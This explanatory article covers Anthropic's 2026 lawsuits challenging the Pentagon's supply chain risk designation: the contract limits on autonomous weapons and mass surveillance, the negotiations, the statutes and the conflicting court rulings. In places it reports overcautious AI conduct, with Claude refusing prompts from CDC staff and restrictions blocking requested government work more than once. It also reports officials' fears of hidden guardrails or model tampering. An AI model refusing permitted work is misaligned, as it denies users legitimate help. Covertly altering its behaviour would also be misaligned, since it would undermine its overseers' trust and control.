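# Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon over its supply chain risk designation

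## The dispute, the government's orders and the two lawsuits

*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* is the name of two lawsuits that Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, filed on 9 March 2026, one in a federal trial court in California and the other in a federal appeals court in Washington. Both challenge the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. In US procurement law, that phrase means the risk that someone will sabotage or subvert a product or system the government buys, though two statutes define it in different words. The Pentagon applied the label after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that forbid the military from using its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using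 Anthropic's technology.

The two lawsuits have had conflicting results so far. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August 2026. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under the other statute, and Anthropic has asked that court to rehear the case. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the designation at issue in California unprecedented.

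Anthropic, led by chief executive Dario Amodei, is a privately held public benefit corporation, a form of company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Claude is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from enormous datasets and can then write, answer questions and, with the right tools, carry out tasks by itself. The main defendant is the US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025 and is also called the Pentagon. Besides Hegseth, the most important official is Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who negotiated with Amodei and then wrote the Pentagon's case for the designation.

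### Claude in government before the break

For about two years the government was, as far as anyone has shown, satisfied with Anthropic's products. Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, the versions of Claude that Anthropic made for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. Other military contractors also built Claude into products and services they sold to the government, so Anthropic had a good deal of federal business in which it was not the contractor.

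The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which clears firms for secret work, examined Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance that allowed it to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified and "controlled unclassified" information. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

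The Pentagon's terms included both usage limits throughout. Lin found no sign in the record that anyone at the Pentagon had identified a supply chain risk in Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

The government's lawyers often cite the one problem that arose, in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or carelessness, or that it disliked how Anthropic resolved it.

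The judges who ruled against Anthropic in Washington describe the same good relations, but they draw different inferences from them than the other court did. In the majority opinion, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department took no adverse action against the company in 2024 or 2025 and wanted to expand the relationship.

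### From the two posts to the removal memorandum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to most of what the Pentagon wanted but kept the two limits. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social, his social media platform, that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology." Agencies already using it, including the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. Trump wrote that if Anthropic did not help during that period, he would use the full power of the presidency against it, "with major civil and criminal consequences to follow."

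Hegseth posted on X at 5:14 p.m. Eastern time. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and directed his department to designate the company a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security." He then went much further, writing that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." On its face, this contractor ban covers a firm that sells boots to the Army and uses Claude to answer customers' emails. Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months and said the decision was final.

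Neither man named a statute, but agencies obeyed, some within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the government platform it runs, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP," and on Monday 2 March Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced his department was ending all use of the company's products.

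The legal paperwork came after the announcement. On 2 March Michael finished a four-page memorandum (the Michael memo) setting out why Anthropic posed a risk. Two other senior officials attached it to a joint recommendation, and on 3 March Hegseth made the formal determination. He also wrote to the relevant committees of Congress.

On 4 March Anthropic received two documents dated 3 March. One was a letter from Hegseth under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), a defence procurement statute that grew out of a 2010 law. The other was a notice under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In both, the Pentagon declared in almost identical words that using Anthropic's products presented a supply chain risk, that it needed the statute's powers to protect national security, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available."

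The Section 3252 letter concerns "covered systems," meaning sensitive information systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. The Section 4713 notice, which Anthropic quotes in its *Petition for Review* (2026), concerns "covered procurements" and extends to all the company's products and services that fall within the statute's definitions. It took effect immediately and lasts until the Secretary changes or ends it in writing. The Pentagon also said in the notice that it would take every action the statute allows, including excluding Anthropic from subcontracts. Neither document contains a contractor ban as sweeping as the one Hegseth had posted.

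That same morning Michael had sent Amodei a revised contract draft with the comment "I think we are very close here."

The last step was an internal memorandum from the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer, which Lin's order dates to 5 March. The officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks within 180 days, a period that would have run to 1 September. The components also had to remove the products from the lists and marketplaces the department uses to buy technology, and write the restriction into current and future contracts with defence companies.

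### Why there are two cases

Anthropic had little choice but to sue twice, because the two designations rest on different statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that under the 2018 Act, a company has 60 days after receiving notice of its exclusion to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. That court is one level below the Supreme Court, and the petition skips the district court, where most challenges to federal agencies start. Section 3252 has no such route, so a company challenging a designation under it has to start in a district court. Anthropic gives this reason for filing two suits in a footnote to its petition, which it filed five days after the notice arrived.

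The split shaped what each court could decide. The Washington case concerns only the Section 4713 determination and is against only the Pentagon and Hegseth. In California, Anthropic could also challenge the President's order, the Hegseth post and the conduct of more than a dozen other agencies named as defendants. Fortune (2026) calls the Washington case "separate and narrower", which is accurate about its targets, but the case is weightier in another sense because it went straight to an appeals court.

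Neither court has to follow the other. Appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, where judges may find a D.C. Circuit decision persuasive but are not bound by it. The two courts could therefore reach opposite judgments about the same company and the same week, on much the same evidence, and both judgments would be valid. When the government appealed Lin's first ruling, however, both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to hold the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, so they clearly expected that decision to have some influence.

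The Washington case consists of two petitions. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the court on 4 June that it had received the government's decision about reconsidering the determination. Anthropic had filed a second petition, No. 26-1162, by 18 June, and the judges joined it to the original one, No. 26-1049, on 24 June.

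### What Anthropic claims

The California complaint has five counts:

1. The Hegseth post and the Section 3252 designation were contrary to law and lacked a reasoned basis, in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act.
2. The government punished Anthropic for its speech and its viewpoint, which the First Amendment forbids.
3. The President had no power to issue his order; in lawyers' Latin, he acted *ultra vires*.
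4. The government penalised Anthropic without first giving it the fair process that the Fifth Amendment requires.
5. The agencies that cut Anthropic off imposed a sanction that no law authorised, in breach of a separate section (558) of the Administrative Procedure Act.

In the Washington petition Anthropic makes these claims against the Section 4713 determination:

- It was retaliation under a pretext, in violation of the First and Fifth Amendments.
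- It was arbitrary, capricious and an abuse of the Pentagon's discretion.
- The administrative record does not support it.
- The Pentagon did not follow the procedures the law requires.
- The Pentagon went beyond the authority the statute gives it.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the general rules for how federal agencies make decisions and how people can challenge them. It lets a court set aside an agency's action that breaks the law or is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion." Under settled law, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on considerations that Congress did not want it to weigh, overlooks an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. The challenger has to prove this, and a judge who would have decided differently must still uphold a decision that the evidence allowed. The 2018 Act has its own list of grounds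 for review, in very similar language, and the Washington petition follows that list.

These cases also handle evidence differently from an ordinary lawsuit, in which each side gathers documents, questions the other's witnesses and may present its own to a jury. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally looks at the administrative record, the documents that the agency certifies as the basis for its decision. The court asks whether those documents permitted the decision, and the agency cannot defend it with reasons it thought of later.

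In the California case, Lin found the government's entire rationale in the four-page Michael memo. She cites pages of the record numbered into the 1,500s, but many of those are other agencies' messages about dropping Claude. A judge can look beyond the record on constitutional claims or when there are signs that the agency acted in bad faith. Lin did so on both grounds, so her judgment also draws on sworn statements and an email that the Pentagon had not included in its record.

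### The rulings so far

A company that fears serious harm before a trial court rules can ask for temporary protection, usually a preliminary injunction, which forbids the other side to do something until the judge has decided the case. The plaintiff must generally show that it will probably win and that it faces harm that money could not later repair. The judge also considers fairness to both sides and the public interest. Anthropic asked for an injunction on the day it sued, and Lin granted it seventeen days later. The injunction covered both posts and the Section 3252 designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not make an urgent request to lift the injunction in the meantime.

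A stay has a similar effect to an injunction, but it suspends the decision itself while a court reviews it. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to stay the Section 4713 determination. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April, from judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Katsas and Neomi Rao, denied the request. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the test they applied. Anthropic had to make a "strong showing" that it was likely to win. The judges also had to consider whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would injure the department, and where the public interest lay. The last two questions merged into one because the other party was the government. This test is close to the one for a preliminary injunction, so two courts had applied much the same test to parallel designations within two weeks of each other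 and reached opposite results. The Washington judges did agree to expedite the case, and heard argument on 19 May.

Lin's August ruling was a summary judgment, which is a final decision without a trial. A judge may give one when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters, leaving only questions of law. Both sides asked for one in cross-motions, each arguing that the undisputed facts entitled it to win. Lin had to consider each motion separately and read the evidence in the way most favourable to the party opposing it. She held a hearing on 30 July and ruled four weeks later, six months to the day after the two posts. The government asked her to delay her permanent injunction for seven days, and she declined.

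The D.C. Circuit did not need this step, because an appeals court that reviews an agency directly holds no trial. It decided the case on written briefs, the record and half an hour of oral argument. The judges called for extra briefs in May and June. In August Anthropic sent them another court decision to consider, and the government replied. Katsas and Rao formed the majority in the September decision, and Henderson dissented.

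On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, in which all the court's active judges would hear the case again instead of a panel of three. When Morse (2026) assessed the request's chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November, the court had not yet decided whether to grant it.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
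| 26 March | Northern District of California | Lin grants a preliminary injunction against the President's order, the Hegseth post and the Section 3252 designation. |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | The panel refuses to stay the Section 4713 designation but speeds up the case. |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Anthropic wins summary judgment on Counts I, II and IV, and on Count V against nine agencies; the government wins Count III. |
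| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The panel denies Anthropic's petitions by two votes to one. |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic petitions for rehearing en banc. |

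## Anthropic's position: two limits on military use and a refusal to drop them

Anthropic never objected to working for the armed forces. It says it was the first company to put a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, on the government's classified networks. It disagreed with the Pentagon over two uses of Claude that its contracts had always ruled out. The company argues that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for a purpose it thinks dangerous or wrong, as long as it says so openly and lets the customer go elsewhere.

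### What the limits forbid

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California case, describes the first limit as a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight." On 26 February, chief executive Dario Amodei gave a tighter definition in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which refers to fully autonomous weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets." Under that definition, the ban covers a drone that finds a tank and fires by itself, but not one that waits for a soldier to approve the shot. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, such as those now used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy.

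The older contract wording may cover more. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in Washington in April, says the usage policy for the Pentagon barred Claude's use "in connection with" lethal autonomous warfare. A cautious contractor could read that as barring even the use of Claude to help write software for a lethal autonomous weapon.

The second limit bans the "surveillance of Americans en masse." The ban covers only Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. "En masse" sets no threshold, so an analyst with a list of 5,000 names could not tell from the phrase whether searching those people's records was allowed.

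Anthropic's policy for ordinary customers is much stricter than its terms for the Pentagon. It forbids them to design weapons, exploit weaknesses in computer systems or watch people without their consent. Anthropic lifted many of these restrictions for the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the version in force in January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. Anthropic also built Claude Gov to refuse less often when users wanted help with classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. The remaining limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military was using the model.

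### The reasons for each limit

Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons mostly on engineering grounds. A language model samples its answers from a probability distribution, so it may answer the same question differently each time, and it sometimes produces false statements worded with complete confidence. Someone can catch a mistake in a report Claude drafts, but nobody is there to catch one made by a weapon that picks its own targets, and that mistake may kill civilians or American soldiers. Anthropic says it never trained or tested Claude for this work.

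Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. He also argued that without proper oversight, nobody can count on autonomous weapons to show the judgment of a trained soldier, and that the safeguards they would need do not exist yet.

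The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei's argument about surveillance is that each record is innocuous by itself, but powerful AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and for a whole population. In the past, an agency that bought such records needed people to read them and could never have hired enough. That shortage of labour protected privacy without any action by Congress. In the emails that Lin cites, Anthropic said that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans," and that existing law was not written for this. The company also warned that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

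Amodei had made the wider political argument in January, in an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published while Anthropic was negotiating with the government. He urged "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and wanted "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism." He returned to the subject in a *New York Times* interview on 12 February. The Pentagon later put the essay in its administrative record, where it fills 88 pages.

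### The negotiations

The talks began in September 2025 over a plan to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a secure but unclassified Pentagon network. The Pentagon asked Anthropic for the first time to allow "all lawful uses." A source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) said the phrase hardly matters for unclassified work, where people want help with their PowerPoint slides. Later in 2025, the Pentagon extended its demand to every present and future deployment of Claude, including those on classified systems, where the phrase mattered a great deal and Claude was reportedly the only frontier model. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept its two limits on military use.

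The worst misunderstanding, if it was one, dates from early December. According to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), Michael asked Amodei to imagine that hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them, and Amodei's answer outraged Michael. In *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), the two sides gave starkly different accounts of a conversation about an imagined nuclear attack.

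Michael later said in a declaration to the California court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic denies that it asked for an approval role in military decisions, and Lin took Michael to be describing an offer to allow exceptions. Both sides may be remembering honestly, since an executive who offers to consider exceptions by telephone probably thinks he is being flexible, while a defence official hears that he needs a company's permission to shoot down a missile. By 25 February Anthropic was saying publicly that the military could use its models for missile defence.

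Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from that December meeting until 4 March. The correspondence became public on 30 June, and Dellinger (2026) published the court document in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*. On 15 January Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of his proposed terms. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running its operations.

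This did not persuade Michael. In messages quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), he called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles." He also refused to distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. He can't have had much room to compromise, since Hegseth had ordered on 9 January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the term "any lawful use."

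On 15 February Amodei tried again, suggesting in an email that some of Anthropic's intent may have "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language." Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces the email's opening. On 16 February Axios quoted a Pentagon source who said officials would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand like this."

Fortune (2026) reported that two rivals, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, had accepted the Pentagon's terms in contracts covering all lawful purposes, and that xAI would also deploy its models in some classified settings. Michael's financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, according to The Next Web.

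### The ultimatum of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," said he would love to work with the company and called its concerns "understandable." He also said he could choose from many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

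He then gave Anthropic until Friday to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Under the Act, the government would declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

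After the meeting, a senior Pentagon official told reporters that Hegseth would do both. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated his company as a danger to national security and the other treated its product as indispensable.

The contradiction isn't quite complete, because a government can depend on a product and distrust the firm that makes it, and its dependence makes the distrust alarming. An official quoted by Axios said the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now." But it is hard to see why a department that feared sabotage by Anthropic would want to force the company to tailor a model to the department's needs.

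Fortune reported that Anthropic turned down a "best and final" offer. On 26 February, Amodei published his refusal, writing that the threats did not change the company's position and that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request."

It is unclear how far apart the two sides were by then. According to the news site Coinlive, Amodei told his staff in an internal memo that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had asked to delete a clause on the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data." If so, the talks broke down over the case he had described in public, the mass analysis of purchased records. Yet on the day before the designation he complained to Michael that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines," which suggests a much wider gap. The drafts may have changed in between. The memo is weak evidence because it gives only one side's account. Amodei wrote it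 within hours of the two posts of 27 February and later apologised for its tone.

The two sides kept talking after those posts. On 4 March, in the email where he called the two sides "very close," Michael said he had reviewed Anthropic's last draft with his lawyers and was "running out of time." The next day, after the formal notices had been delivered, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) described a settlement as still possible.

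### What Anthropic does not claim

Anthropic concedes in its court papers that the Pentagon may choose its contractors, bargain over terms and cancel contracts by the ordinary procedures. Neither lawsuit asks a judge to make the Pentagon buy anything. Amodei wrote on 26 February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions," and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the two limits concern "high-level usage areas" and leave operational decisions to the military.

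The Pentagon disputes the claim about particular operations, citing a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another contractor about Claude's use in one operation. Lin found no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop that use. The government does not dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude if it wanted a different supplier. In March he promised to provide the models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the handover took and the government allowed. That leaves only the supply chain risk designation in dispute, and Anthropic says it would have had nothing to sue over if the Pentagon had just ended the contract.

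### A judgement about reliability or a moral veto?

On weapons, the evidence mostly supports Anthropic's claim that it was making a technical judgement. Anthropic offered to help make autonomous weapons work better, which a company with a moral objection to autonomous killing would not do. But Anthropic is more confident in that judgement than its evidence justifies. Its complaint says it has never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, while Lin writes that its view rested on Claude's "training and testing." Both can be true, since general testing shows how and how often a model goes wrong, but then Anthropic inferred that Claude was unfit from its general behaviour rather than from its performance on the task. The Pentagon evaluates each model before deploying it, so it could fairly reply that it would measure that performance itself.

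Unreliability cannot justify the surveillance limit, because a model that made no errors would be better at watching the population and so, on Amodei's own argument, more dangerous. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic cited unreliability as its reason for the weapons limit but called mass domestic surveillance "a violation of fundamental rights." That objection is mainly a moral and political judgement, though it includes some worries about mistakes. Anthropic likewise told the California court that giving up its limits would "contradict our deeply held values." This does not settle whether the First Amendment protects a company that refuses a contract on such grounds.

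Calling the limits a veto still exaggerates them. Someone with a veto decides case by case, whereas a contract term settles a whole category of uses in advance and leaves the supplier nothing to decide during an operation. Only the phone call that Michael described fits his accusation, because someone at Anthropic would have had to say yes or no in the middle of an emergency. A stricter limit with no exceptions would have given the company less power over operations.

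### Does the law already forbid these uses?

The Pentagon publicly dismissed Anthropic's concerns, saying that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that it had no wish to build AI weapons that operate "without human involvement" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If that were the whole story, the two limits would not have restricted anything the Pentagon wanted to do.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system much as Amodei does, as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This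 does not necessarily mean that a person approves each shot. Senior officials must also review and approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, though the Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. Michael, as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is one of the reviewers at the development stage.

A weapon could therefore satisfy the directive and still break Anthropic's limit. "Human involvement" is also a looser standard than a human in the loop, since an officer who launches a weapon and walks away has been involved. The directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress. The laws of war would still apply to any attack, but they contain no general ban on autonomous weapons. A contractor that agreed to "any lawful use" would be agreeing in advance to any later version of the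 policy.

Surveillance law is stronger, but it has the gap Amodei identified. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But in January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read this ruling as requiring a warrant for data it bought. Amodei also told Michael that American law does permit some domestic surveillance. The assurance that mass surveillance is illegal therefore depends on what counts as surveillance, and the Pentagon may not count the use of purchased data.

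Anthropic has a similar difficulty. It says that, as far as it knows, its limits never affected a government mission. That makes the designation look disproportionate, but it is also fair to ask why the company would lose its largest government customer over terms that had made no practical difference. Its best answer is that it was bargaining over future uses, which also best explains why the Pentagon would not sign.

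### Who should set the limits?

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Michael believes the government, not companies, should have the final say. There is a serious democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no such power over Amodei. A military that buys models from four companies would also struggle to plan around four sets of private rules.

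The argument for letting Anthropic set terms is more modest. The company knows how its model fails, and a seller who declines a job does not control the customer. This argument is strongest when the customer can easily go elsewhere. In February 2026 the Pentagon could not easily replace Claude, at least on its classified systems, and a source there told reporters that disentangling it would be an enormous pain. Anthropic's terms therefore constrained the Pentagon more than an ordinary supplier's would have, and officials had some reason to resent that.

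That kind of leverage does not last, because once a rival accepts the work, one company's refusal changes who supplies the model but may not change what the military does with it. Executives at OpenAI and Google share some of Amodei's concerns, Axios reported, but OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter urging their employers to keep the same limits as Anthropic. They wrote that the Pentagon's approach "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

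A company can also change its mind. In *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic Over Mass Surveillance* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Valerie Foushee, who helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, criticised the Pentagon and was equally troubled by reports that Anthropic was retreating from other safety commitments that same week.

Four human rights and technology groups filed a brief in California supporting neither side, which they describe in *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), from the Abolitionist Law Center. They argue that Anthropic's weapons limit overlooks the danger to civilians from the military's semi-autonomous AI, which Anthropic allows the military to use. A tired officer who approves a long list of machine-chosen targets can do much the same harm as a machine acting alone.

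If, as Amodei argued, mass surveillance with purchased data is lawful only because the law has not caught up, the remedy is for Congress to pass a new law, which would bind every supplier and every agency. He noted that the practice has met opposition from both parties in Congress. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

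## The government's position: any lawful use, and a supplier it cannot trust

The Pentagon also holds that limits on military AI should come from the law, but it draws the opposite conclusion, that where Congress has set no limit, a supplier should not set one either. It further argues that Anthropic's resistance to this rule, and its conduct while resisting, showed that the military could not trust the company. Lin roughly accepted the rule, saying the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, but she rejected the judgement about Anthropic and struck down the designation.

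### The contract rule of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of 9 January. Hegseth, who signed the memorandum, wanted AI in everything from office work to "kill chain execution," the steps between finding a target and destroying it. He also wanted to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at every level of classification.

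In a section on replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism," he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The order names no company, but the Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic for nearly the same language since September.

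Hegseth's main reason was speed. He told his staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment," meaning a model whose behaviour does not fully match what people intend. Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough, but Hegseth had already decided to tolerate some unreliability. He did not need to dispute Amodei's claims about Claude's mistakes, because they disagreed about who should weigh the danger.

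The government argues that elected officials should control how the military uses AI. Hegseth wrote in his post of 27 February that the President and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, made the same point after the D.C. Circuit refused a stay in April. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he wrote that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if they are part of its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company."

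Trump has since made the rule a wider policy. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes NSPM-11, a memorandum he issued on 5 June. The memorandum requires the military and the intelligence agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. This helps the government's case a little, since it suggests that officials object to such limits in general and did not invent the objection to hurt Anthropic.

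The rule's weakness is that what counts as "lawful" can change. Crowell & Moring also expected the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons soon, perhaps radically. And in January Hegseth had told Michael's office to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements not found in any statute. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use accepts whatever rules remain after such revisions and waivers. The government sees this as an advantage, because if a supplier could hold the Pentagon to the 2023 version of its weapons policy, the Pentagon would no longer control that policy.

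### From a contract dispute to a security threat

In his four-page memo of 2 March, Michael tried to explain why a company that refuses the rule is dangerous as well as unhelpful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the memo at length. In it, he described a risk that grew in stages.

Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law." Someone may have to interpret those terms during an operation. If a soldier gives a drone a list of twenty vehicles and the drone chooses which to hit, for example, it may be unclear whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare. A commander who has to ask a lawyer loses time, and a contractor who fears breaching its agreement with Anthropic may refuse to run the software. Michael called this an "operational veto" and concluded that seeking one was enough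 to meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

In Michael's account, the risk rose again when Anthropic asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain," which would have made the military depend on the company's staff as well as its contract. He also complained that Anthropic had exploited the talks for public relations and become hostile in the press. His most serious point, as he presented it, was that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations, even though their existing terms allowed it.

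Michael concluded that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had turned into "an unacceptable national security threat." The hardest step in this argument is the inference that a supplier that argues with the Pentagon might also tamper with its product. Michael reasoned that a customer cannot inspect a language model to see what it will do, so the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party." In his view, Anthropic might alter the model or switch it off if it thought the military was crossing one of its lines.

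The government's lawyers have since stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and they have conceded that Claude is technologically no riskier than any other company's opaque model. They still argue that the Pentagon "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models." They fear that Anthropic could quietly train a future version of Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments," whatever the contract said. Lawfare summarises this as a concern about undisclosed guardrails that would put soldiers and civilians at risk.

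This argument is better than Michael's original one because it doesn't require Anthropic to have a secret switch. Hegseth's January strategy strengthens it. He wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, so the Pentagon would repeatedly be taking new software with only weeks to test each version, and would depend heavily on its suppliers' good faith.

But the revised argument makes the contract dispute less relevant. Lin observed that if Anthropic could poison a model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights, accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have removed the danger. Anthropic adds in its Washington brief that a real saboteur would have signed without complaint and then subverted the software in secret. The government can fairly reply that open defiance is still evidence of motive. A company that gives up a $200 million agreement over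 a principle has shown that it takes the principle seriously. Pentagon officials may reasonably wonder what else it would do for the same reason, though that suspicion would apply to anyone with firm convictions.

Michael had few documents to support his suspicion. Only one document prepared for the designation predates the two posts, a vendor's preliminary due diligence report of 26 February. Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described. The government's case for distrust therefore depends mostly on four incidents.

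### The incidents behind the distrust

In 2025 Claude declined some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority in September, found that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion." He connected this to how Anthropic trains Claude. The company teaches it to follow a written "constitution," and co-founder Jared Kaplan says this includes "respecting values such as individual privacy and political freedom."

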